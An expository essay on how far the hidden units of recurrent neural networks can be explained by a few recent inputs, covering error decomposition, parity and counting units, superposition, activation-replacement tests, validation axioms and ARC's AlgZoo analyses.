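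The individual units of an input-switched network have no special status, because one can replace the state with any invertible linear mixture of its units and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same. This doesn't work with a tanh or ReLU, which would act differently on the mixed units. Foerster and colleagues changed coordinates in this way for a 35-unit network that counts how deeply two kinds of brackets are nested, up to a depth of five. The matrix for "[" is hard to interpret in the original coordinates, but in the new ones the position of a single 1 in a row of zeros represents each count, and "[" moves that 1 along by one place. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions have any noticeable effect.

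This describes the network completely, but not in terms of a few lags. A neutral character leaves the counts unchanged, so an open bracket matters until the matching bracket appears, however many characters later.

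## What remains unexplained, and why?

A table of recent characters can mispredict a unit because the character that matters, such as an open bracket, lies further back than the window reaches. The table may also leave out a lag inside the window, or add up effects that depend on each other. The text may also be too short to estimate the averages well. These errors sum exactly to the total error, so one can work out whether more text, a better table or a different kind of description would help.

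### Splitting the error

Let $x_W$ be the last $k$ inputs and $m_W = E[h \mid x_W]$ the conditional mean given all of them. Let $g$ be the best approximation of the chosen form, for instance a table for two of these lags, and $\hat g$ the version fitted to a finite text. On new text, the mean squared error is

$$E[(h-\hat g)^2] = \underbrace{E[(h-m_W)^2]}_{\text{outside the window}} + \underbrace{E[(m_W-g)^2]}_{\text{missed inside it}} + \underbrace{E[(g-\hat g)^2]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

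The cross terms with $h-m_W$ average to zero for the same reason as in the proof that the conditional mean is the best prediction. The product of $m_W-g$ and $g-\hat g$ also averages to zero when $g$ is a table or a sum of functions, because a blend of two tables is another table, and likewise for sums. If the average were not zero, blending a little of $\hat g$ into $g$, or taking a little out, would reduce the error, and $g$ would not be the best of its form. A blend of two small decision trees is usually a larger tree, so for trees the missed variance and the estimation error may not add up exactly.

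The three parts of the held-out error, each divided by the unit's variance, sum to one minus the held-out R². For example, suppose the leaky unit has a window of two inputs, and a table for lag 0 alone is fitted to 25 separate occasions of each sign. Inputs outside the window account for 6.25% of the variance, the omission of lag 1 for 18.75%, and estimation error for 1%, so the held-out R² is 74%.

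For a real unit, estimation error is roughly half the gap between in-sample and held-out R², because a fitted table's in-sample R² is too high by about as much as its held-out R² is too low. If these values are 0.63 and 0.37, estimation error is 13% of the variance. If inputs outside the window account for another 20%, the remaining unexplained 30% comes from inputs inside the window, and a better choice of lags or interactions could recover it.

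### The shared-window test

To measure the variance from outside the window, run the network on pairs of sequences that have the same last $k$ inputs and independently drawn earlier ones. If $h$ and $h'$ are the unit's two activations at the end, the share is

$$\frac{E[(h-h')^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

This equals one minus the correlation between the two activations. By the two-run method described earlier, that correlation is the window's R². For the leaky unit with $k=2$, the final difference is a quarter of the difference two steps earlier. The two earlier states are independent with variance 4/3, so their mean squared difference is 8/3. The final mean squared difference is a sixteenth of this, and dividing it by 8/3 gives 6.25%.

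The test doesn't need a table, so it works even for windows of 50 or 100 inputs, where no text could be long enough to fill one. With independent inputs, one pair of runs covers every window length, because the runs share one input at the first common step, two at the next, and so on. The same pair also covers all units at once.

When inputs are correlated, we must draw each run's earlier inputs from their distribution given the shared inputs. Suppose the leaky unit's inputs repeat with probability 0.9. If we draw the earlier inputs correctly, the share outside a window of two is 2.7%. If we instead join the shared inputs to unrelated earlier sequences, the share is 6.25%, because the joined sequences change sign where they are joined far more often than real sequences do at that point.

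For text, one can search a large corpus for different documents that contain the same $k$ characters. This works for short strings, but longer matches are rare and mostly stock phrases. A model trained to predict text backwards could generate several beginnings for the same ending. Chien and colleagues exchanged the words before ", and", which is a rougher solution because the two halves of a sentence usually share a topic.

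When inputs are correlated, those from before the window can account for only a small share of a unit's activity for two reasons. Recent inputs may already predict the older ones, or retaining the older ones may have done little to improve the network's performance during training. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows analytically that, in linear networks, retaining past inputs becomes less useful as the inputs become more predictable.

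### Running totals

A few-lag approximation fails even for a unit that simply sums its last 100 inputs, although one number, the running total, describes that unit completely. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, each lag explains 1% of the unit's variance and any three explain 3%. Including interactions between lags would not help, because the unit has none.

Networks trained to judge reviews do something similar. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) covers four types of recurrent network trained on three sets of reviews, and describes an LSTM for Yelp reviews in most detail. Two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance of the LSTM's hidden state, whereas the variance in an untrained network was spread over many more.

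Without input, the network's state settled within a few steps and stayed there. A numerical search found about 500 such resting states, which lay along a curve. The curve is an approximate *line attractor*, a row of states in any of which the network can rest. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The curve was aligned with the output weights, so the state's position along it determined the predicted sentiment.

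They then approximated the network near each resting state by a linear one, in which an input's contribution is multiplied by the same matrix at every step. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix gives a time constant $1/|\log|\lambda||$, the number of words after which a contribution along the corresponding direction has fallen to 37% of its initial size. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. By this estimate, the first word of an average review still has 84% of its initial effect along the slowest direction at the end, so the effect there depends on which word it is but hardly on how long ago it appeared.

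These results are for the whole state, and the individual units look inscrutable in the plots. If a unit did follow the slowest direction closely, the last three of 175 independent, equally influential words would explain less than 2% of its variance. But words in a review are not independent, because a positive review contains many favourable words. If any two of the 100 inputs in the first example have a correlation of 0.1, the best weighted sum of three inputs explains 27% of the total's variance, compared with 3% if the inputs are independent. An approximation based on the last few words can therefore predict a running total moderately well, because those words are evidence of the tone of the rest.

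A better description gives each word a score and adds up the scores. It needs no more numbers than a table for a single lag. But like any sum over separate words, it cannot capture negation, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues mention as a weakness of simple word-count models.

### Parity

Suppose a unit records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. As long as one bit is unknown, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so the conditional mean is always 1/2. Any window shorter than the whole history therefore explains 0% of the variance, whereas for a running total each extra lag explains a little more. The shared-window test gives 100% outside the window for every such window. In the Hoeffding decomposition, all the parity unit's variance belongs to the one interaction that involves every input.

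This depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If only 1% of the bits are ones, the last 50 of 100 bits explain about 12% of the variance and the last 90 explain about 66%, because the earlier bits are probably all zeros.

Recurrent networks can learn parity for strings of any length. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) reports that networks trained on short strings reached zero error on strings of up to 10,000 bits. To see how this ability develops, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to ten bits. After each pass through the data, they extracted an *automaton*, a set of discrete states with a rule for moving between them when a symbol arrives. They assigned two strings to the same state if the network had the same activations after both.

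At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge until only a finite set remained. At that point the network also gave the right answer for longer strings.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging of hidden states to continuity. If two nearby states require the same output, moving one towards the other also moves its output in the right direction. According to their theory, two states can merge only if the strings that produced them require the same outputs whatever bits follow. All 103,460 merged pairs in their data met this condition. Merging also requires enough training data, small initial weights and sufficiently long strings, so some states for short strings may remain separate even though parity needs only two states.

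Once the states have merged, every unit has a fixed value for each state of the automaton. The automaton therefore describes all the units at once, including those that carry the parity, which no window of past inputs describes. Its state depends only on the current bit and its previous state, and switches between "odd" and "even" whenever a 1 arrives. This description is recursive, like the network's update rule, but it uses terms that people can follow.

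### Counters and open quotation marks

Networks trained on ordinary text also have units that track recognizable features of their input. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. One LSTM cell started each line with a high value and slowly declined until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one responded more strongly the more deeply the code was indented.

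An idealised line counter would fall by equal steps over lines of exactly 70 characters. If the most recent characters include a line break, they determine the counter's value. Otherwise, the best prediction is the counter's average over the positions still possible. The last three characters explain 12% of the variance, the last ten explain 37%, and the last 20 explain 64%. The number of characters since the last line break explains all of it and takes only 70 values.

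The quotation cell is also difficult to explain. If the same character opens and closes quotations, the text is inside a quotation when the number of marks so far is odd, so the cell computes a parity. Spaces next to the marks usually help to tell opening from closing marks, but only if the window reaches back to a mark. In one example, the cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

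These cells are chosen examples, and the paper does not measure how much of the variance in their activations the descriptions explain. This would be easy to measure by averaging the activation over all steps with the same number of characters since the last line break, then scoring the resulting table of averages on new text.

Karpathy and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of n-gram models. On *War and Peace*, the best network had a prediction loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for an n-gram model that used the last 20 characters. On the Linux code, the best LSTM had a loss of 0.840, against 0.889 for the n-gram model. They call this weak evidence that the networks use more than 20 characters, partly because the n-gram model's smoothing was designed for words. On the novel, the n-gram model stopped improving at seven characters, which may only mean that longer strings were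 too rare to count reliably.

The differences between characters are more convincing. The LSTM's advantage was large for line breaks in the novel and for brackets and white space in the code. For closing braces, it was small when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, grew for distances of up to 60 characters, and slowly declined beyond that.

Most of the networks' behaviour is nevertheless local. The best LSTM gave the correct character a probability below 0.5 at 42% of positions, and at least one n-gram model with nine or fewer characters would have predicted the correct character at 18% of those positions. A smaller LSTM with 1/26 as many parameters made about 44,000 more errors, 36,000 of which an n-gram model would have avoided. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions were most similar to those of a network that saw only one character, and later to those of networks that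 saw two, three and then four.

The gate values hint at which units a few lags might describe. Several LSTM cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, and Karpathy and colleagues call these cells nearly perfect integrators. That label is too strong for a cell whose gate stays at 0.9, because it loses half of an old contribution in about seven steps. No cell had a forget gate that was consistently below 0.1, so none relied on the current step alone. In the first layer of a GRU, however, units appeared from their gates to barely use the previous state, so they are good candidates for a small table.

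A count of steps can also dominate the state when no new input arrives. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) studies small networks that read a short sequence and then write it out again. Output position accounts for a median of 76% of the variation in the RNN's state and 74% in a state-space model's. The paper's reduced model of the RNN is based on only six states, two for each of three positions. If the percentages are too, they are weaker evidence that position dominates, because sorting six unrelated states into three pairs would explain 40% of the variation by chance.

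### A word whose lag varies

Some units depend on a single past word whose lag varies. In English, a verb must agree with its subject, which may be right before it or much further back. In "the boy greets", "boy" is at lag 0 just before the network predicts the verb. In "the boy near the car greets", "boy" is at lag 3, and "car", the noun at lag 0, is irrelevant to the agreement.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for units that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. They used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and set one unit at a time to zero. Only two units had an unusually large effect. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects. Without it, the network chose the right verb form for sentences like "the boys near the car greet" 48.0% of the time, down from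 92.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects, and without it, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

The units do this through their gates. At the subject, the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets the new one in. The forget gate then stays open and the input gate nearly closed until the verb, so another noun cannot overwrite the value. However, at the word right after the subject, the input gate is still partly open, perhaps to allow for compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

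Such a unit looks like a mixture of several lags, as did the earlier unit that copied lag 1 or lag 3 depending on a marker. With five equally likely lags and independent signs, each lag explains 4% of the variance, and a sum over all five explains 20%. If the words reveal which noun is the subject, most of the missing 80% is unexplained because a sum of separate lag effects can't use some words to select which lag matters. A table with an entry for every sequence of five words could recover it, but filling in the table would take far more text than exists. When longer phrases separate the subject from the verb, some of the variance also depends on words outside the five-word window.

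A better description is "the number of the current subject", with rules for when the unit stores, keeps and releases it. Finding the subject requires grammar, and Lakretz and colleagues identified another unit that signals an intervening phrase and has strong connections to the two number units. Most of their evidence comes from constructed sentences, although removing unit 776 also lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on sentences from a natural corpus. Lakretz and colleagues make no precise predictions for the steps before the subject and after the verb. We therefore don't know how much of the two units' variance in running text this description would explain.

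The other units also carried number, but less robustly. The researchers trained a linear decoder on the activity of every unit except the two number units, recorded as the network read the subject. The decoder still worked a few words later, but it was wrong almost every time at a second noun with the opposite number. Together, these units seem to follow the number of the most recent noun. The distance back to that noun varies but is usually short, so a table of a few words should work better for them than for the two number units.

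### Noise

Every unit discussed so far is a function of the recorded inputs, even if it depends on many of them. If a network also receives random noise, no description based on the task's inputs can explain the variance that the noise causes.

Adding independent noise with variance 0.25 to each input of the leaky unit makes noise account for 20% of the unit's variance. If both runs of the shared-window test receive fresh noise, the unexplained share is 25% for a window of two inputs and levels off at 20% for long windows. A very old input or the starting state could produce a similar plateau. Running the network twice on the same full input sequence from the same starting state distinguishes noise from these other causes, because only noise can then make the activations differ.

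In an extreme case, the only input is Gaussian noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks, given only this noise, to reproduce the output statistics of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each of which produces output symbols with its own probabilities. The simplest version had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step.

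Without noise, the activity of the trained networks always settled at a single point, so all lasting variation came from the noise. With noise, the activity moved around a closed loop, slowly through regions that were each associated with one output symbol and quickly between them. Noise built up in one group of units until a small set of "kick neurons" started the move to the next region. Torre and colleagues confirmed the role of these neurons by intervening on them. For hidden Markov models with more connections between states, the networks combined several such loops.

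An analyst who recorded the noise could in principle explain every unit from past inputs. But the networks studied in detail receive 100 random numbers at each step, so even ten steps contain a thousand inputs, and the units that collect noise are again a kind of running total. It is more useful to say which slow region the network is in and how close it is to the next crossing. An analyst can then predict a unit's typical activity and the chance of a switch, though not exactly when the switch will happen.

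Language models that write text by random sampling do not have this problem. Each randomly chosen word becomes the next input, so the text contains everything the units depend on.

### Many lags in one unit

A unit can also be hard to describe briefly because the network must store more items than it has units. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* proposes an extreme design that avoids this by giving each lag its own block of units. New input enters only the top block, and at every step each block passes its contents to the one below. Each unit therefore depends on exactly one lag, and a table for that lag explains it completely. However, the state grows with the length of the sequence.

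In a smaller state, the lags must share units. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes a network whose state stores a whole sequence as a sum of vectors, one for each symbol. The recurrent weights make each symbol's vector point in a different direction at each lag. To recover the symbol at lag $K$, one multiplies the state by a matrix specific to that lag, calculated from the weights, and picks the largest entry of the result.

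Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied which directions a network learns. Their networks had to repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps, so they had to store $k+1$ inputs at once. Most had only two units, which allow at most two perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than two lags by letting their directions overlap, and they call this *temporal superposition*. The output for one lag then includes some of the signal from the others.

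In the networks with a linear update, each step turned and shrank the direction of an input, so old inputs spiralled towards zero. Suppose an input initially affects only the first unit, and each step then turns its direction by 30° and shrinks it by 10%. If inputs are independent and have equal variance, lags 0, 1 and 6 explain 63% of the first unit's variance. Lag 3 explains none of it, but is the most important lag for the second unit. Listing the important lags for each unit makes the pair look arbitrary, but the rule of turning by 30° and shrinking by 10% describes both units exactly.

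When inputs were rare, nonlinear networks learned a different arrangement. Their output layer used a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values, and the directions of all inputs not yet due lay in the region where the output stays at zero. After the delay, the ReLU in the update removed an input all at once, whereas in the linear networks it faded. In such a nonlinear network, a window of $k+1$ inputs is nearly sufficient, and the error of a few-lag approximation comes from the lags it omits within that window.

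The number of things to remember grows in proportion to the number of input features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts $d(k+1)$ combinations of feature and age for $d$ features and a delay of $k$ steps. With five features and a delay of one step, a two-unit network kept the three most important features and dropped the others. With longer delays, it eventually kept only one. Sharma and colleagues explain that a feature is useless for this task unless the network retains it for the full delay. In networks with 100 units, 75 features and a delay of two steps, which makes 225 combinations, the best performers also kept the largest directions out of the output until they were due.

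Describing the state as a whole, with one direction for each feature at each age, works better for such units. It is unknown how often trained language models need this kind of description, because the theory assumes that inputs are independent, and the nonlinear results also assume that they are rare. Sharma and colleagues concede that rarity in time may be a strong assumption.

### Position stored as size

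Networks can separate lags by size as well as by direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, gradually closed all their gates as they read. They added each symbol to the state in the same direction wherever it occurred, but with a size that depended on its position, which the researchers call an "onion" representation. The network outputs the symbol with the largest size, receives it back as input, and removes it from the state, so that the next symbol becomes the largest.

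To test this explanation, they replaced a symbol in the state by subtracting its vector and adding another one, both scaled for the position, and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They compared this with exchanging separate linear subspaces for single positions or for pairs of neighbouring symbols:

| Share of sequences repeated as intended | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 512 units |
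|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed the scale instead of learning how it changes with position, accuracy with 64 units fell to 21%. The scaled replacement also works on larger networks, even though these have room for separate subspaces. They attribute this to the larger networks' gates, which also close one after another and so can be approximated by a mixture of scales. They add that onion representations suit recall in a fixed order and may not be useful in more complex tasks.

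Under this code, a single unit depends most on the earliest inputs, whereas units usually depend most on recent ones. If each symbol's contribution were half the size of the one before, the first of nine symbols would explain about 75% of the unit's variance and the ninth about 0.001%, although the network still has to repeat the ninth. Since the sequences vary in length, the first symbol can be at any lag from 0 to 8 when the network finishes reading. A table that counted positions from the start of the sequence would therefore describe the unit much better than one that counted back from the present. Recovering the later symbols as well requires removing the earlier ones in order, as the network does.

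## Does a high explained variance mean that the unit is understood?

A tiny share of a unit's variance can strongly affect the output, as the ninth symbol did in the onion code. An approximation with a high R² may therefore leave out what the output depends on.

### When the output reads the residual

Take two hidden units that share a large component $c$ and differ by a small one, $s$:

$$h_1 = c + s, \qquad h_2 = c - s.$$

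The two components, $c$ and $s$, are independent with mean zero and variances 9 and 1. Suppose $c$ depends on the last few inputs and $s$ on much older ones. A table of recent inputs then captures $c$ and misses $s$, so its R² is 0.9 for each unit. But if the output layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, the output is $2s$. The table's prediction of the output is always zero, so its R² for the output is 0.

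If the output layer adds the units instead, the output is $2c$, which the same approximation reproduces exactly. It still does so if we swap the variances, although R² then falls to 0.1 for each unit. So a low R² does not prove that an approximation is useless either.

What matters is how the residuals of different units combine. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_e$ that of the residuals. For an output with weights $w$,

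$$R^2_{\text{output}} = 1 - \frac{w^\top \Sigma_e\, w}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_e = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $w = (1, -1)$, both products equal 4, so R² is 0. The R² of a single unit depends only on the diagonal entries, 10 and 1.

Suppose an output averages 100 units, each equal to the approximation $c$ plus a residual with variance 1, and $c$ explains 90% of each unit's variance. If the residuals are independent, they nearly cancel in the average, and $c$ explains 99.9% of the output's variance. If all units have the same residual, $c$ explains 90% of it.

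### Replacing the activations

A stronger test is to run the network on new text, replace the unit's activation with its predicted value at every step, and measure how much the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) rises. In the example above, if the network has to report the sign of $s$, its accuracy would fall to chance.

The rise in loss needs a scale. A natural one compares the approximation with a constant, the unit's mean:

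$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{approx}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If the loss is 1.5 bits per character with the unit intact, 2.5 with the constant and 1.7 with the table, the table recovers 80% of the increase caused by the constant. For a unit that hardly affects the loss, that increase is close to zero, so the percentage means little and even a poor replacement passes the test.

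It also matters where the replacement value goes. Passing it only to the output layer, while the recurrent update keeps using the true activation, tests whether the approximation is good enough for the current output. Feeding it back into the recurrence lets it affect all later states, so errors can accumulate.

For example, let the inputs be independent random signs, and let unit A equal $x_t - x_{t-1} + 0.1m$, where $m$ is +1 or −1 depending on a marker before the start of the text. The last two inputs explain 99.5% of A's variance. Unit B adds up the values of A. The differences mostly cancel, so after 100 steps B equals $x_{100} - x_0 + 10m$, with a variance of 102. If we replace A with its two-lag approximation and feed that into B, B loses the term $10m$, and the R² between the altered and the true B is 2%. An output computed directly from A would barely change.

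How much errors accumulate depends on how quickly the effect of past states decays. If the network contracts by a factor $\lambda$ at each step and each replacement adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. This bound is $2\varepsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $100\varepsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.99$.

Testing a description by restarting from the true state at every step gives the same result as letting it run by itself if we replace every unit at every step with a function of the true recent inputs, because no trace of the previous state survives. The two tests differ when we replace only some of the units, or when the description is recursive, like a running total. With a recursive description, restarting from the true state can give a much lower error. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report a low error for their linear approximation of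 an LSTM, but they computed each next state separately, so this does not show how far the approximation would drift over a whole review.

Replacing activations with separate predictions for each unit can produce combinations that the network never reaches, and these may cause part of the rise in loss. The loss may also rise only slightly even when the approximation is poor, if other units carry the same information. Still, replacement tests the trained network itself, whereas Sun and Lu's experiments used new networks that computed only n-gram terms.

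### Interpretable units and important units

Units that are easy to describe are not necessarily the ones the network relies on. Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite work by Morcos and colleagues (2018) suggesting that units with interpretable behaviour, such as responding selectively to one class, are no more important for performance than other units. They warn that studying only single interpretable units may therefore mislead us about how an RNN functions, so they analysed the whole state instead.

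This finding applies here only by analogy, because being selective for a class is a different property from being predictable from a few lags. Some interpretable units clearly do matter, such as Lakretz and colleagues' two number units, but the researchers had selected those for their effect on accuracy. Choosing the units with the highest R² does not ensure that they matter.

### Axioms for a valid interpretation

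Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn tests like these into a set of requirements. They treat a network as a chain of components and an interpretation as a second chain of the same length, made of steps that people can follow. An *abstraction* function translates activations into the symbols of the interpretation, and a *concretization* function translates the symbols back into activations. The interpretation is valid with error $\varepsilon$ if four conditions each hold for a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the inputs:

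| | One component at a time | All components up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values agree | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Output stays the same after replacement | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

In an RNN, the components could be the time steps. Predicting an activation from the inputs alone would then test prefix equivalence, using squared error instead of a yes-or-no comparison. Predicting it from the true previous state would test component equivalence.

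The conditions in the right-hand column do not follow from those in the left. If each step of an interpretation is wrong for 1% of inputs, the interpretation could be wrong for every input after 100 steps. If the mistakes were independent, all 100 steps would be right for 37% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues examine a well-known analysis of a transformer that learned modular addition and find evidence resembling both single-component conditions, but none for the other two.

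They also object to methods that compare only outputs, because these don't directly check whether the explanation's intermediate steps correspond to the network's. In the two-unit example, suppose the output is $h_1 + h_2$ and someone describes the units as $c + 5$ and $c - 5$. Together the descriptions give exactly the right output, but each has an R² of −1.6.

Checking the axioms only requires counting violations on a test set. Applying them to hidden units takes some adaptation, because they require exact equality and therefore discrete values. Palumbo and colleagues tried them on only two small transformers, the second of which decides whether logical formulas have a solution. They regard the axioms as necessary but not always sufficient.

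They compare against the network's own outputs, whereas loss compares the outputs with the right answers. The results can differ, because two networks that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on as many as 10% of inputs.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC applies a more demanding criterion to the small ReLU networks in *AlgZoo*. The family it has studied longest takes a sequence of independent Gaussian numbers and returns the position of the second-largest. The units start at zero and have no offsets. The output layer uses only the final state to score each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

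ARC defines an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its accuracy deduced from the weights, which it calls a *mechanistic estimate*. The obvious alternative is to run the network on random sequences and count the correct answers. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if there are ten positions to choose from, one could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore plots an estimate's mean squared error against the computation it needs, and compares the curve with that of random sampling.

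Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate a network's accuracy. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. With 16 units and ten inputs, this takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Since a single estimate may be close by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of a network, made, for instance, by adding noise to its weights.

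A table of average activations cannot meet this criterion however high its R², because the averages themselves come from samples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also covers internal parts, so a correlation between two units on 100 samples is not evidence that they are correlated in general. ARC is this strict because it wants to estimate the chance of rare and catastrophic behaviour, which may never occur in a sample. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

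### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through has two hidden units and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, so it has to pick the smaller one. Each unit is exactly a function of the inputs at lags 0 and 1. After rescaling the units so that their input weights are +1 and −1, ARC finds weights that give

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \max(0,\; x_1 - \alpha \max(0, x_0) + \beta \max(0, -x_0)), \\ h_2 &= \max(0,\; -x_1 + \gamma \max(0, x_0) - \delta \max(0, -x_0)), \end{aligned}$$

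where $\alpha$ and $\delta$ lie between 0 and 1, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are at least 1. Setting all four to 1 by hand turns the units into $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$, and the network is then always right. In this perfect version, each input alone explains about 43% of a unit's variance, and their interaction explains the other 15% or so.

The trained network makes about one mistake in 13,000. To explain why, ARC examines the difference between the two output scores. Because the network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs without offsets, this difference is $p x_0 - q x_1$, with positive constants $p$ and $q$, in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, comparing the coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, high accuracy requires the coefficients to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$.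 The answer is therefore wrong in about $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000. Matching this precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of sequences.

R² is too coarse to detect such a small discrepancy. Suppose someone describes the output of the perfect network as $1.01x_0 - x_1$ instead of $x_0 - x_1$. The description explains 99.995% of the variance, but it gives the wrong answer for about one in 630 sequences, 20 times as often as the trained network does.

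ARC's stricter test, *surprise accounting*, also counts the length of the explanation. Each check whose result one could not have predicted adds at least one bit. The signs of ten weights and the sizes of four add 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. ARC thinks the ten-parameter network plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. R² does not penalize length, so a table with 65,536 entries can get the same score as a one-line formula.

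### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking the regions one by one no longer counts as an explanation, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC instead used approximate symmetries among the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. It produced two estimates, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

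These estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version with 99.99% accuracy.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The largest of the three has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for groups of units that receive almost nothing from the rest, and found that units 2 and 4 approximately follow

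$$h_{2,t} = \max(0,\; h_{2,t-1} + h_{4,t-1}), \qquad h_{4,t} = \max(0,\; x_t - h_{2,t-1} - h_{4,t-1}).$$

If the two units add up to the largest input so far, unit 2 takes over that maximum at the next step, and unit 4 becomes the amount by which the new input exceeds it. Their sum is then the new maximum, so the pattern continues. Three more units build on these two:

| Unit | Approximate value |
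|---|---|
| 2 | Largest input before the current one |
| 4 | Increase in the maximum due to the current input |
| 7 | Largest input so far, minus the current input |
| 6 | The same as unit 7, but leaving out lag 1 |
| 1 | The same as unit 7, but leaving out lag 2 |

In each row, the maximum counts as 0 if all the inputs are negative. Such values are useful for the task because, when the input left out is the largest so far, the maximum of the others is the second-largest.

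If these formulas held exactly, the current input alone would explain about 72% of unit 7's variance at the last step. No single input would explain nearly as much of unit 2's variance, and each of the nine earlier inputs would explain about 9%. Short formulas describe the two units equally well, but only unit 7 looks simple in terms of lags.

ARC extended this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But it does not consider the trained network explained. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units of the handmade network. It also did not account for the errors in its approximations, which are larger for the more complicated units. Above all, it could not use what it knew to estimate the accuracy well, and it now poses this as an open challenge.

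### A fit with an R² of 0.992

In the comments on *AlgZoo*, a reader took up the challenge and described units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let $M_t$ be the largest input so far, $S_t$ the second-largest, and $\delta$ the number of steps since the largest one arrived. The reader approximated what unit $n$ receives from the previous state, before the next input and the ReLU, by

$$(W h_t)_n \approx a_n(\delta)\, M_t + b_n(\delta)\, \max(S_t, 0).$$

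Each unit has at most 20 coefficients, which change with $\delta$ in regular patterns, and the fit has an R² of 0.992. This is a compact description of how these units depend on past inputs, but not a few-lag approximation, since the maximum can be at any lag.

The reader did not claim that this was a complete explanation, and ARC called it a good start. R² was nearer 0.95 for some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, had not looked at ten of the other units, and did not know how the network keeps track of its required output, the position of the second-largest number.

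An R² of 0.992 still leaves an error of about 9% of a standard deviation. For a unit with a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.09. The second- and third-largest numbers are closer together than that in about a fifth of random ten-number sequences. Errors in different units may cancel in the output or add up, and we can't tell which from R². We therefore can't derive the network's error rate of 4.7% from this fit.

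Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network and found that removing almost any unit hurt accuracy dramatically, so an account of four units can cover only part of the mechanism. When he set all inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100% and the behaviour became much easier to see. The hidden state then moves along a spiral, and the output layer converts its position on the spiral into a position in the sequence.

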